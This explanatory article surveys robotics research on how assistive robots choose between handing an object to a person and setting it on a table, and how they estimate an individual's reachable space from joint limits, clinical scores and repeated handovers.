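# How assistive robots can infer where and how to place or hand over objects for a particular person

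## What does a robot have to decide when it brings someone an object?

An assistive robot helps a person with physical tasks they find hard or cannot do alone. To fetch a mug or a medicine bottle, for example, the robot drives to the cupboard, picks up the object, carries it back and delivers it. The delivery depends on the person far more than the earlier steps do, because two people sitting in the same chair may be able to reach different places and may want the object held out differently.

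In a handover, the object passes directly from the robot's gripper to the person's hand. *Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020), a review of the robotics research, defines a handover as a joint action in which a giver transfers an object to a receiver. The robot can also set the object on a surface for the person to pick up, which is a table placement, sometimes called an indirect handover by roboticists.

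Suppose Ruth, who uses a wheelchair, is sitting at her kitchen table and asks a robot for a mug of tea. She can move her right shoulder only a little, but her right elbow and wrist work normally, and so does her left arm. She was right-handed before the shoulder trouble began. The robot has a wheeled base and one arm with a gripper.

### The choices, from the table to the moment of release

The robot has to decide whether to hand Ruth the mug or put it down, where to stand, where in space she should take the mug, which way it should face, where to grip it, and when to let go.

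Ortenzi and colleagues note a tradeoff between placing an object on a table and handing it over. Placing it lets the receiver choose when and how to grasp it, while a handover can spare the receiver some movement. If the robot put a mug on the table, Ruth could finish her page before picking it up, but she would have to reach for it.

Where the robot stands limits its later choices. Human givers and receivers tend to meet roughly midway between their bodies, according to the studies that Ortenzi and colleagues reviewed, and the distance between the two people affects both the place and the height of the exchange. A robot that copies this habit and parks on Ruth's right will offer the mug on the side of her bad shoulder. A robot that stands too close to stretch out its arm may also not look as if it is offering anything. In *Toward Seamless Human–Robot Handovers*, Strabala, Lee and colleagues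 (2013) showed 50 people still pictures of a robot holding a bottled drink in 15 different poses and asked what the robot was doing. "Handing over" was the most common answer for just four poses, which were the only ones with an extended arm.

The transfer point is where the receiver takes the object, and both parties must be able to reach it. Strabala and colleagues watched five pairs of people fetch household items for each other in a room set up as a kitchen. Every handover happened below the receiver's neck, and most happened above the waist. A robot could reasonably start with this range, but it comes from ten people whom the researchers had not selected for difficulty reaching, and some receivers leaned forward to reach the object. Taking a mug at chest height could require Ruth to lift her upper arm, which is her most limited movement.

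Orientation matters most for objects with a handle or a right way up. In the same kitchen study, givers turned the object to suit the receiver in 30% of handovers of a newspaper, book, cup or pot, for instance by rotating a cup so that its handle faced the receiver. In some of the other handovers, the object may already have been facing the right way.

The grip constrains the orientation, because the receiver can take hold only of the part that the giver leaves free. Ortenzi and colleagues give the example of a screwdriver: someone about to drive a screw holds the handle, but someone passing the tool should hold the metal shaft. The right grip also depends on what the receiver means to do next. If Ruth wants to drink, she needs the handle, and a robot holding the mug by its handle leaves her only the hot sides. If she only means to push the mug across to a guest, almost any grip will do.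 The robot grips the mug at the cupboard, so unless it can put the mug down and take hold again, it has to decide how to deliver the mug before picking it up.

Finally, the robot has to decide when to let go. If it lets go too early, the mug falls, and if it lets go too late, it and Ruth pull against each other. Studies of grip force in human pairs suggest that the giver is responsible for keeping the object safe while the receiver sets the timing. A robot that follows this pattern waits for Ruth to pull, and it has to distinguish a pull from an accidental bump. The problem nearly disappears when the robot places the mug on a table, because the table takes the weight.

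Strabala and colleagues group most of these choices under the term "handover configuration", which covers the object's position and orientation and the robot's grip, arm posture and base position. These parts depend on one another. For example, turning the mug's handle toward Ruth may twist the robot's wrist so far that the robot can no longer hold the mug within her reach.

### Before contact and after it

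Ortenzi and colleagues divide a handover into two phases. In the pre-handover phase, the giver and receiver communicate, and the giver grasps, carries and holds out the object. The physical handover begins when the receiver's hand first touches the object and ends when the giver has let go completely and the receiver has the whole weight. The robot therefore makes all of its choices except the release in the first phase, when it has camera images but no force measurements to guide it.

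People do a good deal of their agreeing in that phase, mostly without speech. Strabala and colleagues recorded 27 pairs putting away groceries and packing a picnic basket, and looked for cues that came just before somebody reached out. They found four conditions that together gave an 89% chance that a handover would follow at once:

- in the previous three seconds the hand in question had not received anything, and neither partner had passed something by way of the table;
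- the giver was holding an object and not facing away from the receiver;
- the giver turned to face the receiver, who was looking toward the giver;
- the giver was looking at the receiver or at the object.

The distance between the two people did not help the prediction. These cues determine when a handover will happen, and the two people work out where a little later, as their hands move toward each other and each sees how far the other is reaching. A robot that moves its arm to a fixed point and waits there does not make this adjustment, so its first guess about the place has to be better than a person's would need to be.

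### Reach, range of motion and cost

A robot needs some description of the receiver's body to make that guess. A person's reachable space is the set of positions their hand can get to from their current posture. Ruth's reachable space grows if she leans forward and shrinks if an armrest blocks her elbow.

The space a person can reach depends on their joints. A joint's range of motion is the interval of angles through which it can move. *Active Perception of Upper-Limb Functional Mobility through Human-Robot Handovers* (Semeraro, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) separates this from the functional range of motion, the part of the interval that a person with an impairment can effectively use. It gives each joint an impairment coefficient, from 0 for a healthy joint to 1 for the greatest restriction the model allows. A stiff joint shrinks the reachable space unevenly. Because Ruth can't lift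 her arm much at the shoulder, she can't reach high or distant points, but she can still reach many points near her lap and armrest, mainly by moving her elbow.

Even so, thousands of positions may remain, and the robot needs a way to rank them. A cost function is a formula that gives each possibility a number, with lower numbers being better. Semeraro and colleagues use one to predict how a person will arrange their arm to take a mug at a given place. It has two parts. The first multiplies each joint's movement from its current angle by the impairment coefficient, squares the result and adds up the squares, so moving an impaired joint adds more to the total. The second does the same for each joint's departure from a comfortable reference posture, but multiplies by one minus the coefficient, so it applies mainly to the healthy joints. The researchers then multiply the second part by one twentieth.

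A robot could compare two transfer points with the same arithmetic. In this example, the numbers are invented and, for simplicity, Ruth's arm starts in the reference posture. Her shoulder has a coefficient of 0.8 and her elbow has a coefficient of 0. A mug held in front of her chest requires 20 degrees of movement at the shoulder and 10 at the elbow. The first part of the penalty is (0.8 × 20)², or 256, and the second is 0.05 × [(0.2 × 20)² + 10²], or about 6, for a total of about 262. A mug held beside the armrest requires 5 degrees at the shoulder and 40 at the elbow, so its penalty is 16 plus about 80, or about 96. The armrest position has a much lower penalty, although it requires more total movement (45 degrees against 30). Distance is a poor guide for a similar reason. In a trial with a seated person whose wrist was artificially blocked, *Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation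 to Human Upper-limb Mobility Impairments* (2025) found that the feasible point nearest the hand was not the easiest place to take the object.

But the result is only as good as the formula's assumption that an impaired joint should move as little as possible. Someone chose both that assumption and the factor of a twentieth, and those choices may not suit Ruth if she is trying to get her shoulder moving again.

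### What a single reach can and cannot reveal

An obvious remedy is for the robot to watch Ruth. Suppose it holds the mug out in front of her chest, a little to the right, and she reaches across her body with her left hand to take it. There are at least four possible explanations for why she reached that way.

The woman may take the mug with her left hand because she cannot reach it with her right, or because doing so causes strain or pain. She may have got used to taking things with her left hand since the injury, or she may want to keep her right hand on a newspaper. The robot sees the same movement in every case, but the right response differs. If the cause is ability or comfort, a lower mug might let her use her right hand again. If it is habit, lowering the mug may change nothing. If it is the newspaper, the reason no longer applies once she turns the page.

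Research gives reasons to distinguish what a person can do from what they do out of habit. Semeraro and colleagues define functional range of motion as the mobility a person has available, which may be more than the person shows in any one task. To isolate it, their method assumes that the person holds the trunk still and reaches with the arm alone, and the robot may ask for as many as 25 handovers to estimate just two coefficients, for the shoulder and the elbow. On habit, Ortenzi and colleagues list experience and social convention among the things that determine how people grasp objects, along with the object's shape and the build of the hand.

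People also adapt to the robot, so a smooth delivery is weak evidence of a good one. Strabala and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Aaron Edsinger and Charlie Kemp in which people gave objects to a robot whose hand stayed still, and fitted each object to whatever pose the hand was in. The experiment bears on Ruth only indirectly, because its participants were giving objects, not receiving them. Still, if people make up for a robot's awkwardness without complaint, a robot that counts every completed handover as a success will learn very little about what its user would have liked.

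### Why the robot cannot simply be told

Ruth could settle some of these choices by telling the robot what she wants, and the robot should let her. "Put it on the table" is easy to say. Other choices are harder to put into words because people hand things over, in Strabala and colleagues' phrase, "without conscious thought." Describing how a mug sits in space takes three numbers for its position and three for its orientation, and nobody thinks about their preferences that way. Ruth has a tacit preference, which shows in what she does but which she has never stated and might be unable to state. She would probably notice that a delivery was wrong sooner than she could say how to fix it.

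The robot must therefore infer the preference or ask about it, and both have drawbacks. Questions demand the person's attention at every delivery, and they don't work well for someone who has trouble speaking or remembering. Inference demands nothing from the person, but it is complicated by the four explanations above. The robot also can't rely on what most people like, because preferences differ with how well a person can move their arm. Some recent systems combine asking and inference. *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (2025) describes a robot that works out which object a person wants from spoken and unspoken commands, then uses both explicit and implicit preferences to choose its grip.

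### Robots that bring things to people in 2026

Few robots yet do this work in real homes, and in many of the known cases a person makes the choices. In May 2026 Hello Robot, the company Edsinger and Kemp founded, released Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with a telescoping arm that it sells to researchers and developers for $29,950. In the company's pilots, people with severe mobility impairments use a phone app to steer a Stretch to fetch a drink of water, among other things. They can stop the arm wherever the drink is easiest to take, so the robot doesn't have to infer where that is.

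In *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, an Associated Press report, O'Brien (2026) describes a Stretch 4 robot in the New Hampshire apartment of a couple, one of whom has dementia while the other uses a motorized wheelchair. The robot mostly gives reminders to eat, drink, wash and exercise. The typical version can also hold out a water bottle while a person drinks through a straw, which means delivering the object to the mouth rather than the hand. Robots are "fairly blind and dumb about people today," Edsinger told The Robot Report. He gave the example of a robot that cannot see the child or pet behind it, which is a more basic problem than not knowing a person's preferences.

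Humanoid robots for the home are at an earlier stage. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced in *NEO Home Robot* a $20,000 humanoid from 1X that would fetch items from its first day in a house, with a remote employee guiding it through chores it did not know. In May 2026, 1X planned to deliver the robot to its first private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. NEO may depend on the remote employee more than the announcement suggests. When the *Wall Street Journal*'s Joanna Stern spent a day with it, a company operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it as it took water out of a refrigerator, according to the Russian magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026).

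Another maker, Figure, says its humanoids completed 56% of their trials across 30 unfamiliar houses, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behavior (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. None of them requires the robots to put anything into a person's hand, so the success rate doesn't show how well they would give Ruth her tea.

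## Should the robot hand the object over or set it down?

The robot must first decide whether Ruth will take the mug from its gripper or from the table. Roboticists have mostly neglected this question. Ortenzi and colleagues confined their review to handovers because nearly all the robotics research was about them. In *Placing Objects on Table Is Preferred over Direct Handovers*, Phan and Cosgun (2025) found only two earlier experiments in which people had tried both methods. The two were published 15 years apart, one with people who had motor impairments and the other with people who had visual impairments. Phan and Cosgun added a third, with students. The table did well in all three, though half of the people with motor impairments preferred a handover.

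### Eight patients and 144 deliveries

The oldest of these experiments is the closest to Ruth's case. Choi, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Hand It Over or Set It Down*, tested EL-E, a wheeled robot with one arm on a vertical lift, with eight patients of the Emory ALS Center. ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis) gradually takes away a person's ability to move. The patients, who were 60 years old on average, sat in a mock living room, six of them in wheelchairs, with a table at armrest height on whichever side they found easier to reach. All eight were right-handed and chose the right. The robot brought each person a cordless phone, a medicine bottle and a television remote, three times by each method, for a total of 144 deliveries.

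Table placement succeeded in 70 of 72 trials (97%) and handover in 56 of 72 (78%), but table placement took about 264 seconds on average, compared with 135 for handover. Nearly all of the extra time was spent by the robot, which had to scan the table with a laser range finder and line itself up with the edge. Patients took 1.6 seconds to pick an object up from the table and 1.2 seconds to take it from the gripper.

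To start a delivery, the person shone a laser pointer at the table or at their own lap. On the table, the bright spot marked where the object would go. On the lap, it showed the robot only roughly where the person was, and a fixed rule then determined the transfer point. The robot looked for a face near the spot and drove straight toward it until it was one meter away or met an obstacle, such as the person's feet. It then swept its range finder horizontally, 20 cm below the height of the face, joined up any points less than 2 cm apart, and took the nearest joined-up group to be the person's body. With x measured outward from the robot, y sideways and z upward, the transfer point was

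(x of the body − 0.25 m, y of the body, z of the face − 0.25 m),

which is 25 cm in front of the detected body and 25 cm below the face.

The rule failed when part of the person was too close to the robot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot stops one meter from the face of someone who sits upright, with their chest directly below their face. The transfer point is 75 cm from the robot. If the person leans back or has a large belly, and the detected part of the body is 40 cm ahead of the face, the point moves to 35 cm from the robot, and the arm may not fold enough to reach it.

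In 15 of the 16 failed handovers, the rule produced a point outside the robot's workspace. Nine of those 15 were with one man who had a large midsection. Each participant had nine handovers, so all of his failed. The other six involved three people, and the researchers suspected posture and body size but could not determine the exact causes.

Without those 15 trials, the robot completed 56 of 57 handovers, which is as good as its record with the table. The gap therefore comes almost entirely from one faulty rule, and the researchers planned a simple fix, which was to have the robot back up and try again. The gap still matters, though, because a rule for handovers can fail in more ways. A table is flat and still, while people in wheelchairs recline to different degrees and have footrests of different heights and lengths. The rule also did not account for the person's arms. Even if it had worked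 as intended, the robot would have held Ruth's mug in front of her chest, just below shoulder height, where she would have trouble taking it with her right hand.

When the researchers asked which method felt more comfortable, four people chose the table and four the handover. Those who chose the table liked deciding when and how to take hold of the object, and several people slid a hand and arm along the surface to reach it. Those who chose the handover said they had to move their arms less. None of them gave speed as a reason, although handovers took half the time. The man whose handovers had all failed said he chose the table for that reason, so his vote doesn't show what he would think of a handover that worked. The satisfaction ratings don't show this split, since all eight people gave both methods the top score overall.

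### What the person is doing

A handover also requires the person's attention at a moment the robot chooses. Phan and Cosgun studied the effect of being busy on 25 university students aged 18 to 24. A Stretch 2, an earlier model of Hello Robot's wheeled robot, brought each student an object and either handed it over or placed it on a table. It used each method once while the student played a typing game and once while the student sat idle. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the handover was 6.38 when students were idle and 4.49 when they were busy. Satisfaction with the table barely changed (6.70 and 6.65). Every student preferred the table when busy. *Hand Over or Place On The Table?* (2025), the same researchers' preliminary report on 15 people, also found that handovers made the typing worse.

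The researchers had predicted that students with nothing else to do would prefer the handover, but 77% of them still preferred the table. Their ratings of the two methods were closer. Of the four ratings compared, only perceived safety showed a statistically significant difference, with 6.74 for the table and 6.33 for the handover. In interviews, some students said they had felt anxious about grasping the object wrongly or interrupting the robot. The robot held the object at one fixed height and did not pull its arm back until a researcher signaled it, so the students may have been judging a rather stiff handover.

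Phan and Cosgun conclude that service robots should use table placement by default. (Elsewhere in the same paper they suggest handing objects to people who are idle, for efficiency, which most of their idle students would not have wanted.)

However, "busy" is a crude category. In 2017 Martinson, Quispe and Oguchi ran a video survey on how a person's activity changes the delivery they want. According to Phan and Cosgun's summary, people preferred to approach the robot themselves if they were walking, to be handed the object if they were standing or talking, and to have it put on the table if they were working or eating. This could be because people in conversation, though busy, usually have free hands, and people standing in a hallway may have no table nearby. But participants watching a video could only guess what they would want in the situation. In a second paper that year, Quispe, Martinson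 and Oguchi proposed that robots learn which delivery method each person prefers.

A patent from the same year, *Adapting object handover from robot to human using perceptual affordances* (2017), describes one way to build such a robot. The robot uses its sensors to estimate what the object probably is, whether the room is cluttered, what the person is doing, and its own state, such as a low battery. A model of preferences then uses these probabilities to choose whether to put the object on a surface, wait with it until the person comes, take it to the person, or pass it to someone else who can finish the job. In one example, the room is too cluttered for the robot to move easily, so it would put most objects down for the person to fetch, but it keeps hold of a round one because it would roll away.

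After each delivery, the robot updates the model by asking the person or noting whether the delivery succeeded. These are design proposals without supporting findings, and a completed delivery is weak evidence that the person liked the method.

### People who cannot reach or lift from a table

If the robot sets objects on a table by default, someone with a weak or stiff arm has to do more of the work, because they must reach the object, grasp it and lift it. Phan and Cosgun did not test this, since their participants were young students seated at the table. Choi and colleagues report that all their participants could reach and grasp the objects in every table trial. But they had told candidates that they would need to squeeze with at least one hand and move an arm, and they excluded people with severe arm impairments. They also put the table beside each person's chair, and the objects weighed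 between 90 and 116 grams. Ruth's mug weighs several times as much when full, and her kitchen isn't arranged to suit her right arm.

A table can also support a weak arm, as it did for the patients who slid a hand along it, whereas a gripper held out in the air cannot. So a person who cannot hold an arm up may find the table easier, while a person who can hold it up but cannot stretch it out may find the handover easier. The object's position on the table also matters. Ruth can take the mug with little shoulder movement if the robot puts it at the edge near her right elbow, but if it is in the middle of the table, she has to lift it with her arm outstretched.

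Setting the object on a table will not work for some people, so the robot has to hand it to them. In *Older Adults' Medication Management in the Home*, Prakash, Beer and colleagues (2013) had a PR2, a human-sized research robot with two arms, hand a medicine bottle to 12 people aged 68 to 79 in a home-like laboratory. Eight of the 12 thought the robot held the bottle at the right distance, while some of the others found it slightly too far away. Some wanted the robot to stop closer so that they did not have to lean forward, though one participant felt that closer would have intruded on their personal space. The bottle was farther away partly because the researchers had, for safety, programmed the robot to extend its arm less than it did in informal demonstrations.

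All 12 participants lived independently and reported good to excellent health, but the researchers had encouraged them to think about their future needs, and one raised the situation where "I can't get my hand out of the bed even." Someone in that state couldn't reach a bottle on a bedside table, and a handover would work only if the robot could bring the bottle all the way to their hand. For people who cannot hold the object at all, Choi and colleagues suggest that the robot may need to keep holding it while the person uses it.

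Table placement is harder to justify for medicine, even when the person can reach the table. Some of Phan and Cosgun's students said it might not be immediate enough for medicine or a ringing phone. Half of the 12 older adults wanted a robot to be very insistent about reminding them to take their medication, and one wanted it to "stand right there until I took the medication." A robot that puts the bottle down and drives off cannot do that. A handover confirms that the person has the bottle, although not that they have taken the medicine. Others among the 12 wanted only a friendly reminder, and a bottle left within sight might be enough for them. Prakash and colleagues did not test table placement, so they could not compare it with handover.

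### People who cannot see the gripper

Someone who is blind has a different reason to prefer a table, because the hand can follow its surface to the object. An object in midair could be anywhere within reach, and so could the robot's metal fingers. *Got It?* (Langer, Legler and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 blind or visually impaired people with 20 sighted people. A robot arm with a voice interface delivered a cup, a knife and a spanner to them by both methods, and 97.3% of the deliveries succeeded. All six failures happened with visually impaired participants, and the robot alone was at fault in four. The other two, both in midair handovers, were failures of coordination, such as the person telling the robot to open its gripper before they have hold of the object.

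Both groups found it easier to take objects from the table, but the difference was much larger for the visually impaired group. On a ten-point scale of ease, visually impaired participants rated the midair handover of the knife 6.35 on average, while sighted participants rated it 9.35. Some of the difficulty came from this particular robot. The researchers had planned for it to estimate each person's posture and hand position, but the face masks participants wore during the pandemic made the method unreliable, so the robot held every object out at the same place. The gripper also blew a stream of air to show where the object was, but it was too weak for most people to notice.

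In this experiment, placing the object on the table was also about a minute faster than handing it over (4 minutes 46 seconds against 5 minutes 46 seconds), whereas Choi and colleagues found the handover faster. Both results reflect how the researchers built the systems rather than an inherent difference in speed between the methods. EL-E spent its time measuring the table, while the later robot spent time coordinating the midair handover with the person by voice.

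At the end, 18 of the 20 visually impaired participants said they preferred the table, and some explained that they knew where to search for the object. Yet when they could choose the method for the first three deliveries, they had chosen midair about 80% of the time, as had the sighted participants. Langer and colleagues suspect curiosity about a new machine. The difference may also arise because people made those choices before trying both methods but stated their preference afterward. Still, the choices did not shift over the three deliveries, so one or two midair handovers were not enough to put people off. A robot that had learned its user's preference from those three choices would have kept offering objects in midair to people who said an hour later that they wanted them on the table.

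### Choosing for one delivery

Setting the object down is a reasonable first choice if the person can easily reach a clear surface and lift the object from it, especially if their hands or eyes are occupied. Handing it over is the better first choice if there is no such surface, if reaching takes the person a lot of effort, if the object would roll, or if the person needs it immediately.

The choice depends partly on the object. When the robot sets an object on a table, it does not have to leave a handle free for the person, so it can hold the object wherever its grip is firmest. One of the ALS patients had trouble with handovers because the gripper covered too much of the object, and he suggested holding it by one end. With a knife, however, a handover lets the robot cover the blade and offer the handle, which reduces the risk that the person will touch the edge. This would matter most to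 people who cannot see the blade, but visually impaired participants found the knife hard to take in midair.

The robot can also carry the object to the person on a tray, which lets the person choose how to grasp it without reaching as far as a table. Some early service robots, such as Care-O-bot 3, had a tray on the front for this purpose. Choi and colleagues list the tray as an option between their two methods but did not test it, and they knew of no trial of such autonomous delivery robots with older or motor-impaired people. With a tray, the robot has to stay until the person has taken the object. If the person rests an arm on the tray, as the patients did on the table, it has to take the weight without tipping.

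A robot that switches between methods must also make clear which one it is about to use. In pilot sessions, Phan and Cosgun saw students hold back because they expected the robot to put the object down, or reach out too early because they expected a handover. The researchers solved this by placing a label with the name of the method near each participant. At home, the robot could say which method it will use.

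The robot could also let the person decide. Choi and colleagues set the method for every delivery, as did Phan and Cosgun, while Langer and colleagues let people choose it only for the first three. At home, the person could say which method they want, or point. EL-E's users pointed the laser at their laps before a handover and at the table before a placement, so a robot could treat the pointing as the choice. If Ruth is too absorbed in her newspaper to point, the robot can put the mug by her elbow and offer to hand it to her instead.

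## How can a robot tell what a particular person can reach?

Ruth has to be able to reach the mug, whether the robot hands it to her or sets it by her elbow. The length of her arm is easy to measure, but the limits of her joints are not.

### An arm made of two links

The simplest useful model treats the arm as two rigid rods with a hinge between them. One rod is the upper arm, and the other is the forearm and hand together. If their lengths are a and b, and the elbow bends by an angle θ from straight, the distance from the shoulder to the hand is

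d = √(a² + b² + 2ab cos θ).

Suppose the upper arm is 0.30 m long and the forearm and hand together are 0.40 m. A straight arm reaches 0.70 m from the shoulder. With the elbow at a right angle, the hand is 0.50 m away, and if the elbow can bend 140 degrees, the hand can come within 0.26 m of the shoulder.

If the elbow cannot bend more than 30 degrees from straight, the hand can come no closer to the shoulder than about 0.68 m, so it can only move within a shell around the shoulder that is about two centimeters thick. This person could take a mug at nearly full arm's length but not one close to their chest, unless they moved their body. A closer object is therefore not always easier to take, and a robot that brought the mug nearer after a failed handover would make things worse.

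A stiff shoulder limits the direction of a person's reach more than its length. Suppose Ruth can raise her upper arm only 40 degrees forward from where it hangs, but her elbow bends the full 140. When she raises her upper arm that far and holds her forearm level, her hand is 23 cm below her shoulder and 59 cm in front of it. At shoulder height she can reach only 52 cm forward, compared with 70 cm for an unrestricted arm. She cannot reach anything more than 17 cm above her shoulder. So Ruth needs the mug lower, while the person with the stiff elbow needs it farther away.

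Models in this field usually give the human arm seven joint angles (three at the shoulder, two at the elbow and forearm, and two at the wrist). With this much freedom, a person can often take the same mug in many different postures.

### Shrinking the healthy limits

A robot can record someone's restrictions compactly by starting with the limits of a healthy joint and pulling them inward. Semeraro and colleagues do this with the impairment coefficient, α. In the simplest case, where the person's measured posture matches the model's reference posture, the new limits are

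lower limit = q_min + α (q_ref − ζ − q_min)

upper limit = q_max − α (q_max − q_ref − ζ).

Here q_min and q_max are the healthy limits, taken from published body measurements, and q_ref is the joint's angle in a reference handover posture. The margin ζ is 5 degrees, so even a fully impaired joint keeps some movement.

For example, if an elbow has healthy limits of 0 and 140 degrees and a reference angle of 90 degrees, a coefficient of 0.5 narrows the limits to 42.5 and 117.5 degrees. In the two-link arm, this keeps the hand between 37 and 65 cm from the shoulder. A coefficient of 1 narrows the limits to 85 and 95 degrees, which keeps the hand about half a meter from the shoulder.

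Using one number per joint is convenient, but it moves both limits toward the reference angle in the same proportion, and real restrictions can be lopsided. For example, no coefficient can describe an elbow that bends only from 0 to 30 degrees, because the limits in this example always move toward the reference angle of 90 degrees.

An earlier version of the formula, in *Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation to Human Upper-limb Mobility Impairments*, narrows the joint's limits toward its starting angle, leaving a margin of about 10 degrees on each side. If the stiff elbow starts at 20 degrees and has a coefficient of 1, its limits become 10 and 30 degrees, which is nearly right. But these limits depend on how the person was sitting when the robot arrived. The method also requires someone to enter the coefficients in advance, so it doesn't give the robot a way to find them.

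### Measuring free movement

The most direct way is to record the person moving their arm everywhere it will go. Keyvanian, Johnson and Figueroa (2023), in *Learning Realistic Joint Space Boundaries for Range of Motion Analysis*, did this with 24 motion-capture cameras and 27 markers on the upper body. Participants moved each joint through its range, as in a clinical examination, and then explored the space around them while an operator demonstrated movements. The researchers used an algorithm, a one-class support vector machine, to fit a boundary around the recorded combinations of joint angles. A robot can treat only the postures inside this boundary as possible.

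The boundary captures how the limits of different joints depend on one another. How far someone can rotate their upper arm depends on how high they have raised it, for example, and the arm cannot pass through the chest. A model with a separate, fixed minimum and maximum for each joint leaves out these constraints, so it allows some postures that nobody can adopt.

A model built from other people's movements can wrongly rule out postures that a particular person can take. Keyvanian and colleagues ran their recordings of participants through PosePrior, a model of valid human poses based partly on athletes' stretching exercises. Depending on the participant, PosePrior rejected between 5.7% and 36.9% of the postures that person had taken.

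The four participants were healthy and wore weights and resistance bands on the right arm to imitate the effects of a stroke. The researchers divided the range of the restricted arm by that of the free arm, and got 0.48 for the severe restriction, 0.64 and 0.65 for the two moderate ones, and 0.71 for the mild one. (On this index a lower number means more impairment, the reverse of the impairment coefficient.) These values match the order of severity, but four people are too few to show that the index could distinguish levels of impairment in real patients. The free arm is also an imperfect reference, because one right-handed participant could move the restricted right arm farther than the free left arm in some directions.

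Few homes have room for 24 cameras, but reach can be measured more crudely with one. *Sensor-Based Reachable Workspace Assessment for Tracking Upper-Extremity Mobility Changes over Time* (Chan, Farrens and colleagues, 2026) used a Microsoft Kinect depth camera placed 2.3 meters from a seated person. The person raised a straight arm in four vertical planes and then swept it sideways at navel and shoulder height, which took about a minute per arm. Software mapped the surface around the shoulder that the hand could reach and adjusted its area for arm length, so that people of different sizes could be compared.

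A robot with a depth camera could in principle run this test from across the room. But because the elbow stays straight, the test measures only the outer surface of the reachable space. A person whose elbow bends no more than 30 degrees could get a perfect score and still be unable to take a mug offered close to their chest.

Semeraro and colleagues raise another objection to measuring free movement. People use their joints differently when they reach for something than when they stretch each joint as far as it goes, so the range the cameras record may differ from the range a person uses in a handover.

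### Predicting reach from a therapist's scores

People in rehabilitation often already have clinical scores. In *GRACE*, Liu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict a person's functional range of motion from their scores on two standard tests. In the Action Research Arm Test, a person grasps, grips and moves objects while a therapist scores each task on a four-level scale. The Fugl-Meyer Assessment measures patterns of movement and coordination. One part of the network compresses all the scores into four numbers. Another part uses those numbers to predict whether the person can adopt a given posture, described by three shoulder angles and one elbow angle.

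The training data came from 11 healthy people in their twenties. Elastic bands between a belt and the right arm restricted their movement in three ways, which an occupational therapist helped design to imitate patterns common after a stroke or in diseases such as multiple sclerosis. Each participant did the clinical tests and a motion-capture session under each restriction and without bands. Each participant in each condition counted as a separate "user", which gave 43 "users" after one recording was lost to a technical error.

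When the researchers trained the network on ten people and tested it on the eleventh, it predicted that person's range better than a version without scores, but slightly worse than a version given which of the four conditions the person was in. When they held back a whole condition from training, the network with scores did better than both alternatives, which suggests that it had learned more than a list of four categories.

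However, the scores did not help the network distinguish between people with the same restriction. After training on ten such people, it did no better on the eleventh than a model that ignored the scores. So a robot using this method might learn from Ruth's scores that she has a familiar kind of stiff shoulder, but it would give her much the same limits as anyone else with one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two tests may miss some of what determines a person's range, and that more tests might help. Ten people may also be too few for the network to learn such differences.

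Even coarse predictions can be useful. Five of the 11 participants put the bands back on and took a television remote, a medicine bottle and a water bottle from a robot arm. They grasped the object significantly more often when the network chose the position than when the robot assumed they could reach anything within 30 cm of where their hand rested. In simulation, the researchers made the robot more cautious by having it count a posture as possible only if the network gave that posture a probability of at least 95%. The person then succeeded more often but did less of the movement, a tradeoff involved in choosing where to hand over an object.

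### Handovers as probes

The scores go out of date, and a therapist has to update them. Semeraro and colleagues want the robot to find the coefficients itself by offering an object in different places and watching how the person reaches for it. They use a particle filter, a method that keeps many guesses and gives more weight to those that fit the evidence.

1. The robot starts with 50 random guesses. Each is a pair of coefficients, one for raising the upper arm forward and one for bending the elbow, and all have equal weight.
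2. The robot holds out a mug at a random point within a box-shaped region in front of the person.
3. The person takes the handle, or gets as close to it as they can, and a camera system records the angles of the shoulder and elbow.
4. For each guess, the robot calculates the posture that someone with those coefficients would use. It applies the shrunken limits and the cost function that penalizes movement of impaired joints.
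5. The robot raises the weight of guesses whose predicted posture is close to the recorded one and lowers the weight of the others. The weighted average is its new estimate.
6. The robot offers the mug somewhere else. It stops once the remaining guesses have agreed closely for three handovers in a row, or after 25 handovers.

Sometimes a few guesses hold nearly all the weight. The robot then replaces the whole set with slightly altered copies of the better guesses.

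The two-link arm shows why this takes so many handovers. Suppose the robot holds the mug at Ruth's shoulder height, 60 cm in front of her, and is considering only two guesses about her shoulder. If her shoulder were healthy, she would raise her upper arm 54 degrees and bend her elbow 63 degrees. If she couldn't raise her upper arm past 40 degrees, she would bend her elbow 79 degrees and still fall 7 cm short. The cameras record 41 degrees at the shoulder and 77 at the elbow, which is much closer to the second prediction.

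But the researchers set a wide tolerance for mismatches, with a standard deviation of about 26 degrees, so this handover moves the weights only from 50:50 to about 57:43. After ten handovers with equally clear results, they would be about 94:6. The robot can learn as much from a failed handover as from a successful one. In this example, Ruth's hand stopped where a stiff shoulder would have stopped it.

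The researchers first tested the method on 1,600 simulated people, one for each combination of 40 shoulder coefficients and 40 elbow coefficients. The average error was about 0.05 when the elbow was severely restricted and between 0.08 and 0.09 when it was not. For the elbow in the earlier example, an error of 0.09 would shift the estimated limit for straightening the arm by about 8 degrees. The robot needed 20 to 24 handovers on average, and it settled on an estimate before the 25th in only 434 of the 1,600 cases.

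These errors would probably be larger with real people, because the simulated person moved according to the same model that the robot used for its predictions. The simulation therefore shows that the method can recover the coefficients if people move exactly as the model predicts. But in the trials for *Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation*, which used a similar arm model, participants took the object in postures slightly different from those the computer had planned for them. A particle filter would treat such differences as evidence about impairment.

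The physical test had one participant, a 32-year-old man without an impairment. He reached freely, then with his shoulder half or fully restricted, and then with his elbow half or fully restricted, for which he wore a harness. The robot settled on an estimate after 11 handovers when his elbow was fully restricted. It took 22 when his shoulder was fully restricted, because the early offers had mostly made him bend his elbow.

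The method did worst when his elbow was free and his shoulder had little or no restriction. Its estimate of the elbow coefficient was then off by 0.4. In the earlier example, this error would place the hand's range at 35 to 67 cm from the shoulder instead of the actual 26 to 70 cm. The robot would wrongly rule out 9 cm of reach close to the body, but only 3 cm at the far end.

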